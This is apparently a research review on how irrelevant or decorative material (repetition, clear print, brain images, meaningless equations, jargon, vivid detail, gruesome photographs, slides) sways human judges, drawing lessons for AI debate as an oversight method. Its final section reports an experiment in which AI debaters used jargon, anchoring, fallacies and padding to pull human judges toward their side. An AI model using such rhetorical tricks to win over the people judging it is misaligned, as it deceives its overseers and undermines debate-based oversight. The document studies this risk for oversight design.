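Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalysed 32 studies and found values of γ from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. With 20 repeated and 20 new claims, a γ of 0.41 gives a reliability of about 0.63. A γ of 0.04 gives a reliability of 0.02, which means that almost none of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between people. Low reliability shrinks any observed correlation with personality towards zero. Testing more people does not solve this, because a larger sample makes the estimated correlation more precise but does not correct its bias towards zero.

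The reanalysis shows that finding resistant judges would take a longer or better test than many experiments have used, but it does not establish which traits matter. Choosing judges by occupation is not a safe substitute for such a test, since Zajdler and Schnuerch cite a study in which professional fact-checkers were also more inclined to believe claims they had seen before.

### Clear print, rhyme and polished speech

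Repetition is only one way to make a claim feel easy to process. Mikell and Powell cite evidence that people rate statements as truer when the print is clearer or the font easier to read. In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often.

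Rhyme also seems to make statements more convincing. In 2000, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh compared unfamiliar rhyming sayings, such as "woes unite foes", with non-rhyming versions, such as "woes unite enemies". People thought the rhyming versions described human behaviour more accurately. In 2018, Newman and Schwarz tested the effect of audio quality by playing good or poor recordings of scientists. Listeners thought better of the research and the researcher when the audio was good.

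Polished presentation can also make people think they have understood more than they have. Carpenter and colleagues (2013) filmed one lecturer giving the same short talk twice, once confidently and once haltingly from notes. Students who watched the confident version expected to remember more, but both groups did about equally well when tested. Similarly, a well-written case could leave a debate judge feeling informed but no better able to tell whether it is right.

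Each of these findings rests on far fewer experiments than the effect of repetition does. The results for repetition are also a poor guide to the size of these effects, because repetition makes a sentence familiar as well as easy to read, while clear print only makes it easy to read. Some of the findings have little to do with AI debate, since two AI systems that argue in text usually appear in the same typeface and have no spoken delivery. Wording is still relevant, because one debater can write in short, plain sentences while the other has to explain a complicated truth.

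### Brain images and talk about the brain

Scientific decoration should work differently from easy wording, since readers often cannot understand it. Pictures of brain activity are the best-known example. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) reported three experiments in which such pictures made articles about brain research more convincing.

In the first, 156 students each read three invented news articles that drew unsound conclusions. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because both television and arithmetic activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of the same results and one with neither. The students rated from 1 to 4 whether the scientific reasoning made sense, and gave the highest ratings to articles with a brain image, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations. Bar graphs did not raise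 the ratings.

The second experiment compared brain images with equally colourful maps of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The 128 students rated the reasoning 0.20 standard deviations higher with the brain images, but the difference falls just short of significance in an ordinary two-sided test. In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw a brain image agreed more with the article's conclusion, by 0.40 standard deviations.

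This third result attracted much attention, and a team that included Newman and Garry, who had run the photograph experiments, tried to build on it but had trouble getting the effect at all. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, therefore repeated the third experiment ten times, online and on paper, with 1,971 people in total. (This is not the Michael who led the New York debate study.) When they combined their results with the original data, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14, compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

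A picture of macadamia nuts can affect belief, while a brain scan hardly does. Michael, Newman and colleagues suggest that this is because a scan does not help people imagine anything. To someone who does not know where the frontal lobes are, it may be no more useful than an ink blot. This explanation is speculation, but it fits the fluency account. If it is right, a picture has to make sense to judges before it can sway them.

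The effect of irrelevant neuroscience described in words has held up better. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, describe the original experiments, which Weisberg and colleagues published in 2008. One item concerned the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who lacks the knowledge, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which explains nothing further.

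Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. The novices and students found bad explanations more satisfying when neuroscience was added. The experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it. Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated the test of bad explanations in five experiments with 797 people. Across these experiments and the original data, adding neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.57). People had evidently not just become sceptical of everything to do with the brain.

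The two lines of research fit together if the effect comes mostly from words about the brain. The articles in the brain-image experiments already discussed brain activity, so a picture may have added little. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) describes an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues that supports this. People preferred explanations with irrelevant neuroscience to those without it, but adding a brain image made no further difference.

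Extra neuroscience also makes an explanation longer. In one study of 322 people, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying. But Väth and colleagues note that several studies have found that length doesn't fully explain the effect of neuroscience.

Väth and colleagues' own results were mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation in class, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad one scored close to zero either way. These students knew some biology and saw a single example, so the researchers followed up with a preregistered online study of 430 people, using all 18 of the original items. In that study, adding neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little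 expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. The researchers found no clear sign that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, though they had planned for 1,000 participants.

Participants in the online study were also poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some neuroscience experts gave the bad ones high marks. Nobody pointed out to the participants that the bad explanations were circular, as an opponent in a debate could.

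A recent meta-analysis that Väth and colleagues cite pooled 60 experiments on how irrelevant neuroscience, in words or pictures, affects people without expert training. The average effect was 0.25 standard deviations, though there were signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Words had more effect than pictures. Neuroscience raised ratings of how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well people felt they understood it, by 0.28 standard deviations, but it raised agreement with the conclusion by only 0.09.

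The researchers drew this distinction after seeing the data. Eleven of the 18 results on agreement also came from the original brain-image experiment and its replications, so the low figure partly reflects the weak effect of pictures, although the other seven results were small too. If the distinction is real, irrelevant neuroscience should influence a debate judge, who has to decide which answer is right, less than it influences someone scoring the quality of responses for RLHF.

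Debate has a disadvantage here too, because it puts two cases side by side. In the same meta-analysis, the effect was larger when each person saw material both with and without neuroscience (0.28) than when each saw only one kind (0.18). Photographs showed a similar pattern.

### Graphs, equations and jargon

Tal and Wansink, then at Cornell University, reported in 2014 that a simple bar chart could make a drug seem more effective, even though graphs ought to be a milder form of decoration than brain scans because most readers understand them. Tal describes the experiments in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first, 61 people recruited online read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of colds from 87% to 47%, and half of them also saw a chart of those two numbers. Those who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a nine-point scale, compared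 with 6.12 among those who saw only the text. With the chart, 97% thought the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% without it.

A second experiment with 56 students found a difference of about a point on the same scale. Students who saw a chart remembered the size of the reduction no better than the others, so the chart had not simply made the information clearer. In a third experiment, 57 shopping mall visitors read about an anti-inflammatory drug. Those who also saw its chemical formula expected it to work for about six hours, compared with about four for the rest.

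These small experiments found large effects that have not been replicated. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt, by Dragicevic and Jansen in 2018, which failed to reproduce the findings. The bar graphs in McCabe and Castel's first experiment had not improved ratings of the reasoning either. A debater would therefore seem to gain little from a chart that only repeats the text, though a chart that adds real data would be evidence.

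Equations may be more promising for a dishonest debater, because many readers cannot check them. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 Americans online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. To one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence with an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects". He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation and its symbols had nothing to do with the abstract.

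On average, the abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher than the one without. The difference depended on people's training:

| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Eriksson had predicted that people trained in the humanities and social sciences would be impressed and that those trained in mathematics and science would not, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. Experience of reading research did not protect people. However, the groups may differ in more than mathematical training, and the largest advantage comes from only 31 people. The comparison is close to debate because each person weighed a decorated text against an undecorated one. But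 they judged the quality of research from a short summary rather than deciding between two answers, and no one pointed out that the equation was meaningless.

Technical vocabulary could work the same way. Tal cites a 2004 study by Haard, Slater and Long in which people read advertisements for unproven remedies such as shark cartilage. People judged the product descriptions more convincing, and the products more beneficial, when the text included scientific terms they did not understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor". People may also mistake a name for an explanation. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer explanations that add an empty label for the phenomenon.

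Jargon should make a claim more believable by making it look scientific, but it also makes the claim harder to read, which by the fluency account should make it less believable. Väth and colleagues cite research by Silas and colleagues on COVID-19 vaccine messages, which suggests that clear and simple information persuades better than technical language. The outcome may depend on whether readers blame their confusion on the writer or on their own ignorance. A debate judge knows less than the debaters by design, and so has some reason to blame their own ignorance. An honest opponent could help by restating the point in plain words or asking what the jargon adds to the argument.

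### How well each effect has held up

This ranking reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Clear print, rhyme and sound share a row because each has been tested in a modest number of experiments.

| Effect | Main evidence | How well it has held up |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 182 studies combined by Ye and colleagues, and a Registered Report by Henderson and colleagues | Very well, at about 0.37 standard deviations, but much weaker when people judge truth at the first reading |
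| Irrelevant neuroscience in words | Five replications by Michael, Newman and colleagues, and 430 people tested online by Väth and colleagues | Well among non-experts, for how satisfying an explanation seems; doubtful for agreement |
| Clear print, rhyme, good sound | Individual experiments on each | Plausible, with much less evidence than repetition |
| Meaningless equations | 200 people tested by Eriksson | A single experiment, with no effect among people trained in mathematics or science |
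| Brain images | Ten replications by Michael, Newman and colleagues, with 1,971 people | Poorly, with an effect close to zero |
| Simple graphs and chemical formulas | Small experiments by Tal and Wansink | Poorly, with a failed replication on record at FORRT |

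## Vivid detail and visual exhibits before mock jurors

A jury trial resembles an AI debate more closely than any of these experiments. Two advocates with opposed interests try to convince people who did not see the events and have no special training. Psychologists study jury decisions with mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a shortened case and then give a verdict. Many of these cases include an opposing witness or lawyer, so researchers can test whether an opponent weakens the effect of irrelevant material.

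### Whether vivid messages persuade

Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review of the laboratory evidence found little support for the usual argument for colourful exhibits, which is that vivid information persuades better than dull information. They judged the effect "weak if existent at all", according to *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016). Nisbett and Ross had made the case for vividness in 1980, arguing that concrete, emotionally interesting detail holds attention and comes to mind easily later. In a 1988 experiment by Collins, Taylor and colleagues, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but those messages changed their opinions no more than dull ones did.

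Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might work mainly by attracting attention, and so would make no difference in a laboratory, where everyone is already paying attention. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested this and found nearly the opposite. When people came across a message seemingly by accident, colourful language and metaphors made it less memorable and less persuasive. When the experimenters told people to pay attention, vividness made no difference. This is mildly reassuring, because a debate judge is also expected to pay attention.

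One explanation is that vivid detail helps when it illustrates the main point and distracts when it illustrates something else. Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin (2011) call the first kind figural vividness and the second ground vividness. In the bridge debate, a description of rust flaking off the cables would be figural, and a description of the brass band on opening day would be ground.

Smith and Shaffer (2000) tested this explanation in two experiments, reported in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*. In the first, 45 students read a message about smoking, alcohol and weight. One version warned of "bloody, bone-crushing accidents" after drinking, and another said that alcohol slows reactions to a snail's pace. Students recalled an average of 6.5 arguments from the version with relevant images, and 4.2 from either the version with irrelevant images or the plain one.

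In the second experiment, 288 students had a minute to read a case for not telling the public about every terrorist threat to airlines. Half read strong arguments and half read weak ones, such as the claim that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The students then rated the proposal from 1 to 9.

| Version of the message | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
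| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Images that fit the argument | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |
| Images that did not fit | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |

Irrelevant imagery seemed to make readers worse at telling a good case from a bad one, which is a loss of sensitivity (d′) and not just a bias towards "true". That would be worse for debate than the usual effect of photographs, because illustrating both sides equally would not fix it. The evidence is only moderately strong, since the clear difference was between the two vivid versions. Irrelevant images did significantly worse than plain text only among students who did not much enjoy thinking hard, and a direct test of whether that trait mattered fell short of significance.

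Some of the benefit of the "fitting" images may also have come from their content. One described the people who phone in threats as "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, which implies that most threats are harmless and so gives an extra reason to keep quiet about them.

Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis covers 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages changed attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.43), and intentions by 0.39. Without outlying results, these figures fall to 0.17 and 0.22. They think publication bias is unlikely, but their plots are lopsided, as they would be if studies were missing, and their formal tests for bias fell just short of significance (p = .07 and .09).

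They also found no sign that it mattered whether the vivid material fitted the argument. However, the interval for that comparison runs from −0.21 to 0.39, so the difference could be larger than the average effect. Most of the experiments tested advertisements or health messages on students, with nobody arguing the other side. Many also compared a personal story with statistics, which changes the evidence as well as its vividness.

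Shedler and Manis (1986) ran an experiment closer to a debate, which Wylie Communications cites in *Concrete writing style moves readers to act*, a guide for business writers. Mock jurors heard eight arguments that a woman was a fit mother and eight that she was not. Some heard trivial vivid details in the favourable arguments, such as that her son had a Darth Vader toothbrush, and others heard them in the unfavourable ones. On a ten-point scale, the first group rated her fitness at about 5.8 and the second at about 4.3. The details shifted the jurors' judgment even though both sides presented the same number of arguments. Jurors remembered the vivid arguments better, but the researchers' analysis suggested that this was not why they found them more convincing.

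### Trivial detail from opposing witnesses

Detail can also make the speaker more credible. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave mock jurors conflicting eyewitness accounts of a road accident and of a robbery and murder. In the accident case, judgments of negligence depended on the relative amount of detail from each side's witness. In the murder case, more detail from the prosecution's witness affected judgments of guilt. Some participants said that a witness who remembered more details probably remembered the offender better too.

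A later experiment by the same pair, which Bell describes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, shows how much the opponent's response can matter. Students read a summary of a criminal case in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant and a defence witness said the culprit was someone else. In one version, the defence witness said the culprit had dropped "a few store items", and in another, "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". If nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the extra detail had no significant effect on verdicts. If she admitted that she could not remember them, 47% of students convicted when the defence witness had been vague, and 6% when he had named the sweets and the drink.

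Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, found a similar imbalance among 283 students judging a convenience store robbery case. Giving details improved a witness's ratings when the opposing witness gave none. The 41-point gap in Bell and Loftus's experiment is so large that it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on its size, and Bell notes that four later studies of how minor details affect judged honesty found no significant effects.

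The Milk Duds don't show who committed the crime, but they could be evidence about the witness's memory. Mock jurors who drew that inference were being reasonable, though they may have been wrong. Bell cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified a culprit correctly had worse memory for peripheral details. If that holds generally, a witness's recall of trivial details is slight evidence against the identification.

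An AI debater has no memory of the events, but a judge who cannot see the source text might still take precise detail as a sign that the debater has read it carefully. A debater could then gain an undue advantage by asking for a trivial detail that the opponent cannot supply. This should be less of a danger when both debaters can look the detail up in the same text.

### Gruesome photographs

Photographs of murder victims are the exhibits courts worry about most. They usually show that someone died violently, which is often undisputed, and provide little evidence of who was responsible. But they can be relevant, since wounds can indicate what weapon the killer used or whether the killing was deliberate. Bandes and Salerno (2015) argue that a photograph's added persuasive power is closely tied to its emotional impact, and that whether the emotion interferes with a decision depends on the emotion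 and the purpose of the decision.

Douglas, Lyon and Ogloff reported in 1997 that mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs were nearly twice as likely to convict. A later attempt to repeat and extend their experiment found no effect on verdicts or sentences, but it was a poor test because participants noticed little difference in how gruesome the material was.

Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006), in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, varied photographs separately from spoken or written descriptions. Mock jurors who saw gruesome photographs felt angrier at the defendant than those who saw none. But 41.2% convicted after seeing gruesome photographs and 38.2% after seeing neutral ones, both significantly higher than the rate without photographs. Seeing any photograph therefore seemed to matter more than whether it was gruesome, which looks more like the truthiness effect than an effect of anger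 alone.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found a similar pattern. Guilty verdicts were more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, but the effect was small. The effect was larger when gruesome photographs were compared with no visual evidence, but that comparison overstates the effect of gore and may also reflect real information in the photographs.

Salerno controlled for the information in gruesome photographs better than most researchers. In a first study, 193 online mock jurors read descriptions of the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs from the case. Some also saw gruesome photographs, either in colour or in black and white. Jacobs reports in *For Gruesome Crimes, Color Photos May Lead to Guilty Verdicts* that the colour photographs increased convictions by causing disgust, while the black-and-white versions did not. Since both versions show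 the same wounds, it is hard to argue that the colour ones simply gave jurors more evidence. However, this is an indirect effect through disgust, which can be statistically significant even when overall conviction rates differ little.

Salerno also predicted that colour photographs would make jurors less responsive to strong defence evidence, according to CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*. Salerno reasoned that disgusted people want someone to blame and so pay less attention to evidence that would clear the defendant. An honest debater would have trouble persuading a judge in that state, even with a good reply.

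Most AI debaters argue in text, so gruesome descriptions are closer to what they could use, but results on the effect of these descriptions conflict. In the 2006 experiment, they affected neither mock jurors' emotions nor how often they convicted. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 34.4% of mock jurors convicted after gruesome evidence, compared with 13.9% without it, although the evidence against the defendant was the same.

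Victim impact statements, in which victims or relatives describe the harm a crime did to them, are another form of emotional language. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* describes a review by Kunst and colleagues that included 24 experiments on the death penalty. Seven found that the statements led to more death sentences, and 17 found no effect. These results don't suggest that emotional language reliably wins verdicts, but counting them this way treats a study too small to detect an effect as evidence of no effect. Kunst and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

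### Animations, brain scans and slides

Computer animation can help or mislead jurors, depending on what it shows. In two experiments published in 1997, Kassin and Dunn asked mock jurors whether a man who fell from a building had slipped or jumped. They varied how far from the building the body had landed, so that the physical evidence favoured one explanation or the other. Verdicts followed this evidence more closely when jurors saw it illustrated in a neutral animation than when they only heard it described. Jurors who saw an animation of one side's version of the fall were more likely to reach verdicts that contradicted the physical evidence.

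Both animations were relevant. The neutral one made real evidence easier to understand, while the partisan one presented one side's theory as though it were footage of the event. The partisan animation is therefore closer to the invented memo in the bridge debate than to the photograph of opening day. The experiment is unusual among mock-jury studies because it has a standard for judging which verdicts are better. Most of the others can show only that verdicts changed, because an invented crime has no true culprit.

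More elaborate visuals do not always change verdicts. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, 91 mock jurors saw photographs, three-dimensional digital images or 3D-printed models, and verdicts did not differ significantly between the groups. Each group had only 24 to 34 people, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

Brain images have had little effect in mock trials, as with news articles. In *Visual Attention and the Neuroimage Bias*, mock jurors who saw a brain image were no more likely to convict or to favour punishment than those who saw a bar graph, though they thought the defendant more likely to reoffend. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review, describes two experiments in which expert testimony with a brain image had no effect on sentences. A scan showing damage to areas involved in self-control is arguably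 relevant to how responsible a defendant was, so the lack of effect doesn't simply show that jurors ignore irrelevant images.

Park and Feigenson (2013) varied whether each side's lawyer used PowerPoint slides in a simulated civil case, so their study is the most direct test of what happens when both sides have visuals. Slides helped the side that used them, especially when the other side had none. The slides illustrated the parties' evidence, so they may have helped by making it clearer. Still, the pattern resembles the photograph experiments in which related pictures lost their effect once every claim had one. Both results suggest that unequal presentation is a bigger problem than vividness itself.

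### Exclusion, illustrative aids and instructions

Courts have rules for handling irrelevant evidence, a problem that debate designers are only beginning to consider. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, that is, if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. A judge should therefore exclude evidence that has no probative value, without having to weigh its risk of unfair prejudice.

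Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, of misleading the jury or of wasting time *substantially* outweighs its probative value. This standard favours admission in doubtful cases, so a photograph that shows the angle of a wound will often reach the jury however unpleasant it is. Salerno's results suggest that courts could admit such photographs in black and white, a milder remedy than exclusion.

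Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as slides or diagrams, that help jurors follow the evidence or an argument but are not evidence themselves. A judge may allow an aid unless similar dangers substantially outweigh its usefulness. Jurors may take it into the jury room only if all parties agree or the judge finds good cause. The rule separates material that should change a judge's mind from material that should only help the judge understand, a distinction that also matters for debate. But keeping an aid out of the jury room may not remove its influence. In King-Nyberg's experiments, photographs still had an effect when they were hidden before the judgment.

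The simplest remedy is to tell jurors to disregard something they have already seen or heard. In 2006, Steblay and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of this, with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after judges told jurors to ignore it, but jurors complied better when the judge explained why. Kassin and Sommers found in 1997 that mock jurors disregarded a recording when the judge called it unreliable, but not when the judge said the police had obtained it illegally. People seem more willing to ignore evidence they think is uninformative than evidence they think is true.

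This is encouraging for debate, since the objection to a nonprobative picture is that it is uninformative. But a juror who disregards a recording knows what to ignore. When a picture makes a claim feel true, the person judging the claim may not know that the picture influenced them, and so may not know what to correct for.

There is little evidence on whether instructions about specific exhibits work. One mock-jury experiment found that neither graphic evidence nor a warning about it changed verdicts, so it remains unclear whether the warning would work when such evidence does sway jurors. The American Bar Foundation's *The Probative Versus Prejudicial Effect of Gruesome Photographs in Court* describes a project to test such instructions alongside black-and-white photographs and group deliberation.

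Warnings can also make jurors too suspicious. American courts have used the *Telfaire* instruction to tell jurors how to weigh an eyewitness's identification. In an experiment by Greene, 41% of mock jurors convicted on a strong identification without the instruction. With it, 7% convicted on a strong identification and 3% on a weak one, so the strength of the identification made little difference to their verdicts. Some excess caution may be tolerable in a criminal trial, because acquittal is the default. But a debate judge has to choose one answer, and distrusting both sides equally doesn't help the judge choose the right one.

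### Where the comparison with debate fails

Much of the emotional force in these experiments comes from a victim and a person to blame. Many questions for AI debate, such as whether a piece of code contains a flaw, involve neither. Disgust at a photograph also tends to favour the prosecution, and the defence rarely has a picture with the opposite effect. Opposing AI debaters can usually use the same techniques, so any remaining advantage should depend more on which answer is easier to illustrate.

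A trial judge can inspect an exhibit and exclude it before the jury sees it. In an ordinary AI debate, the same person would rule on the evidence and decide the debate, so they would already have seen any picture they excluded. Real jurors also deliberate together, so one of them can point out that a photograph proves nothing, whereas debate judges have mostly worked alone.

Other differences make mock-jury results look too reassuring. Experimenters choose a photograph or a detail once and test it on people who have never seen the technique before, whereas a lawyer may refine a style over a career. Developers who train debaters on verdicts reward whatever wins across thousands of debates. A trick of presentation that moved the average mock juror only slightly could therefore become common if it worked reliably on the judge who gives the rewards.

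## Rhetorical manipulation in AI debates judged by people

Liu and colleagues used four detective stories to test whether rhetorical tricks sway people who judge AI debates. Each story has a true culprit, unlike the invented crimes in most mock trials. Two AI systems argued and people gave the verdicts, so the experiment is closer to debate-based oversight than the studies of photographs, repetition or juries.

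### Four stories and 68 debates

The stories come from a website of short mysteries, where readers vote on who did it. In each debate, one language model accuses the real culprit and another accuses the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious. In one story, a hostess leaves a diamond necklace on her bed during a dinner party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet. The innocent suspect is Colonel Barrow, a clumsy man in a baggy suit with large pockets.

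A debate has six turns. Each side first retells the story using true facts that favour it, then makes an accusation, and finally rebuts the other side's. The debaters may interpret the facts but may not invent any. The judge reads the debate but never sees the story.

Liu and colleagues generated one plain debate for each story, then added one of four rhetorical devices to one side's argument and rebuttal. They made two versions of each combination of device and side. Each story therefore had 16 manipulated debates and one plain one, for a total of 68 debates across all stories. The other side's speeches stayed the same word for word.

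This makes the comparison clean, since any change in verdicts must come from the rewritten speeches. But it also means that the opponent never responds to the device. The opponent rebuts the plain argument, even when the judge has just read a version full of jargon. In an ordinary debate, the opponent could challenge the jargon or the fallacy, so the experiment measures how far these devices move a judge when nobody objects to them.

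The researchers recruited 400 people online, from 35 countries, to judge one debate each. They paid each judge $4.50, plus 50 cents for naming the real culprit. They excluded 31 people, 29 of them for reading faster than 400 words a minute, a limit that was not in their preregistered plan. Of the 369 people left, 72 judged a plain debate and 297 a manipulated one.

### What each device added

The four devices differ in how much they change the argument itself, so the results do not all bear on irrelevant material.

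Jargon comes closest to pure decoration, because it describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language without adding evidence or reasoning. In one example the researchers gave the models, a slip in a witness's timing is called a "localized temporal inconsistency". A debater could relabel the facts this way whichever suspect was guilty, so the labels have a likelihood ratio of 1.

In anchoring, the speaker picks one reason as a reference point and returns to it in the rebuttal to ask whether the other side's evidence outweighs it. Anchoring adds no facts and resembles the repetition that makes claims more believable, but it does make an implicit argument about which evidence should count most.

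Liu and colleagues used seven kinds of fallacy, including the straw man (attacking a distorted version of what the opponent said) and the false dilemma (pretending that only two explanations are possible). A judge who falls for one of these bad arguments has made a mistake in reasoning, which is different from being swayed by irrelevant evidence.

The last device, verbosity, added content as well as length. The longer speeches gave a second reason to suspect the accused, with its own supporting facts, and the instructions required this material to be relevant. A judge who leans towards the side with the extra reason may be behaving sensibly, especially since the opponent's rebuttal was left unchanged and didn't address it.

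### The shift towards the manipulated side

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues ignored which side was right and looked only at which side used a device. Let Y be 1 if the judge chose the first speaker and 0 if the judge chose the second. Let X be +1 if the first speaker used a device, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. The model is

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX,

where the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). The constant α is the judges' leaning towards the first speaker when nobody uses a device. The coefficient β is the pull of a device towards whoever uses it. If β is positive, judges favour the user of the device, whether that side is right or wrong.

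The researchers estimated α at 0.448 and β at 0.366, so a device multiplied its user's odds of winning by about 1.44 (e^0.366). Under the model, the first speaker wins about 69% of the time with a device and 52% of the time when the second speaker has it instead. Half of that gap is the main result, a shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

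Halving the gap gives the advantage over a plain debate only if a device helps both speakers about equally. The verdicts themselves were less even:

| Who used a device | Judges | Chose the first speaker | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% | 61.0% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% | 69.3% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% | 52.0% |

Compared with plain debates, a device raised the second speaker's share of verdicts by about 21 points but did not raise the first speaker's. First speakers were already well ahead in the plain debates, so they may have had less to gain. The difference could also be partly chance, because the figure for plain debates comes from only 72 judges and is uncertain by about ten points either way. There is stronger evidence that moving a device from one side to the other changed the first speaker's share by about 17 points.

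The model also has no term for the story and treats all 369 verdicts as independent. The interval therefore reflects how much the result might vary with different judges, but not with different stories, of which there were only four.

Judges were right about 51% of the time in both plain and manipulated debates. But the published counts imply that they were right about 60% of the time when the true side used a rhetorical device and about 43% of the time when the false side did. These effects cancelled out in the average because the researchers gave the devices to both sides equally often.

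An accuracy of 51% is close to guessing, so a rhetorical device might sway judges less in debates that made the answer clearer to them.

### The four devices separately

All four devices favoured the side that used them, but none did so significantly on its own.

| Device | Judges | Shift towards its user (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity (an added reason) | 72 | 11.1 | −1 to 22 | .052 |
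| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2 to 20 | .105 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −4 to 18 | .201 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −4 to 18 | .201 |

The p-values are uncorrected, and correcting for the four tests makes each of them larger. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the devices differed in strength (p = .956), though with about 75 judges per device they could have detected only very large differences.

The pooled result doesn't seem to depend on the device with the largest estimate, which added a real reason. The other three shifts average 7.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an interval of about 1.5 to 14. But that average still includes the fallacies. For jargon alone, the data fit a shift of 18 points about as well as a small shift in the opposite direction. A test of jargon by itself would need roughly 350 judges for an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point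 shift.

These were also unusually effective examples of each device, because the researchers screened the debates with six language models acting as judges before showing them to people. They regenerated a manipulated debate until at least one model changed its verdict towards the side using the device and none changed the other way. In a story about a stolen school trophy, five of the six models named the thief correctly after the plain debate, but none did after one version in which the false side used jargon. This result is about AI judges, and it cannot show how often jargon fools them because the researchers selected debates for such changes.

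Because of this selection, 8.6 points probably overstates the effect of jargon or fallacies that appear in a debate by accident. It may understate the effect a debater could have if trained to persuade a particular judge, since the researchers stopped at the first version that swayed one model. But they told the models which devices to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters would learn them unprompted.

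### The advantage of speaking first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

Judges chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong. If the claim to be judged is "the first speaker is right", bias (c) is about −0.28 and sensitivity (d′) is about 0.10. The judges clearly favoured the first speaker and could barely tell whether that speaker was right.

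Liu and colleagues describe speaking order as balanced because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, but the order within each story never changed. The 63% comes from the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, and the 41% from the stories about the trophy and a missing briefcase. The effect of order therefore can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the two pairs, including how strong a case the models could make for each suspect. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase.

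There is a hint in the website's votes that speaking order mattered. Readers of the full trophy story found it easy, voting 1,161 to 156 that the real thief was guilty. They split 1,040 to 742 over the necklace thief. Yet the debate judges did better on the necklace, where the true side spoke first. This is weak evidence, because a debate presents only some of a story's clues and the models may have argued one case better than the other. Showing half the judges the same debates in the opposite order would have separated the effect of order from these differences.

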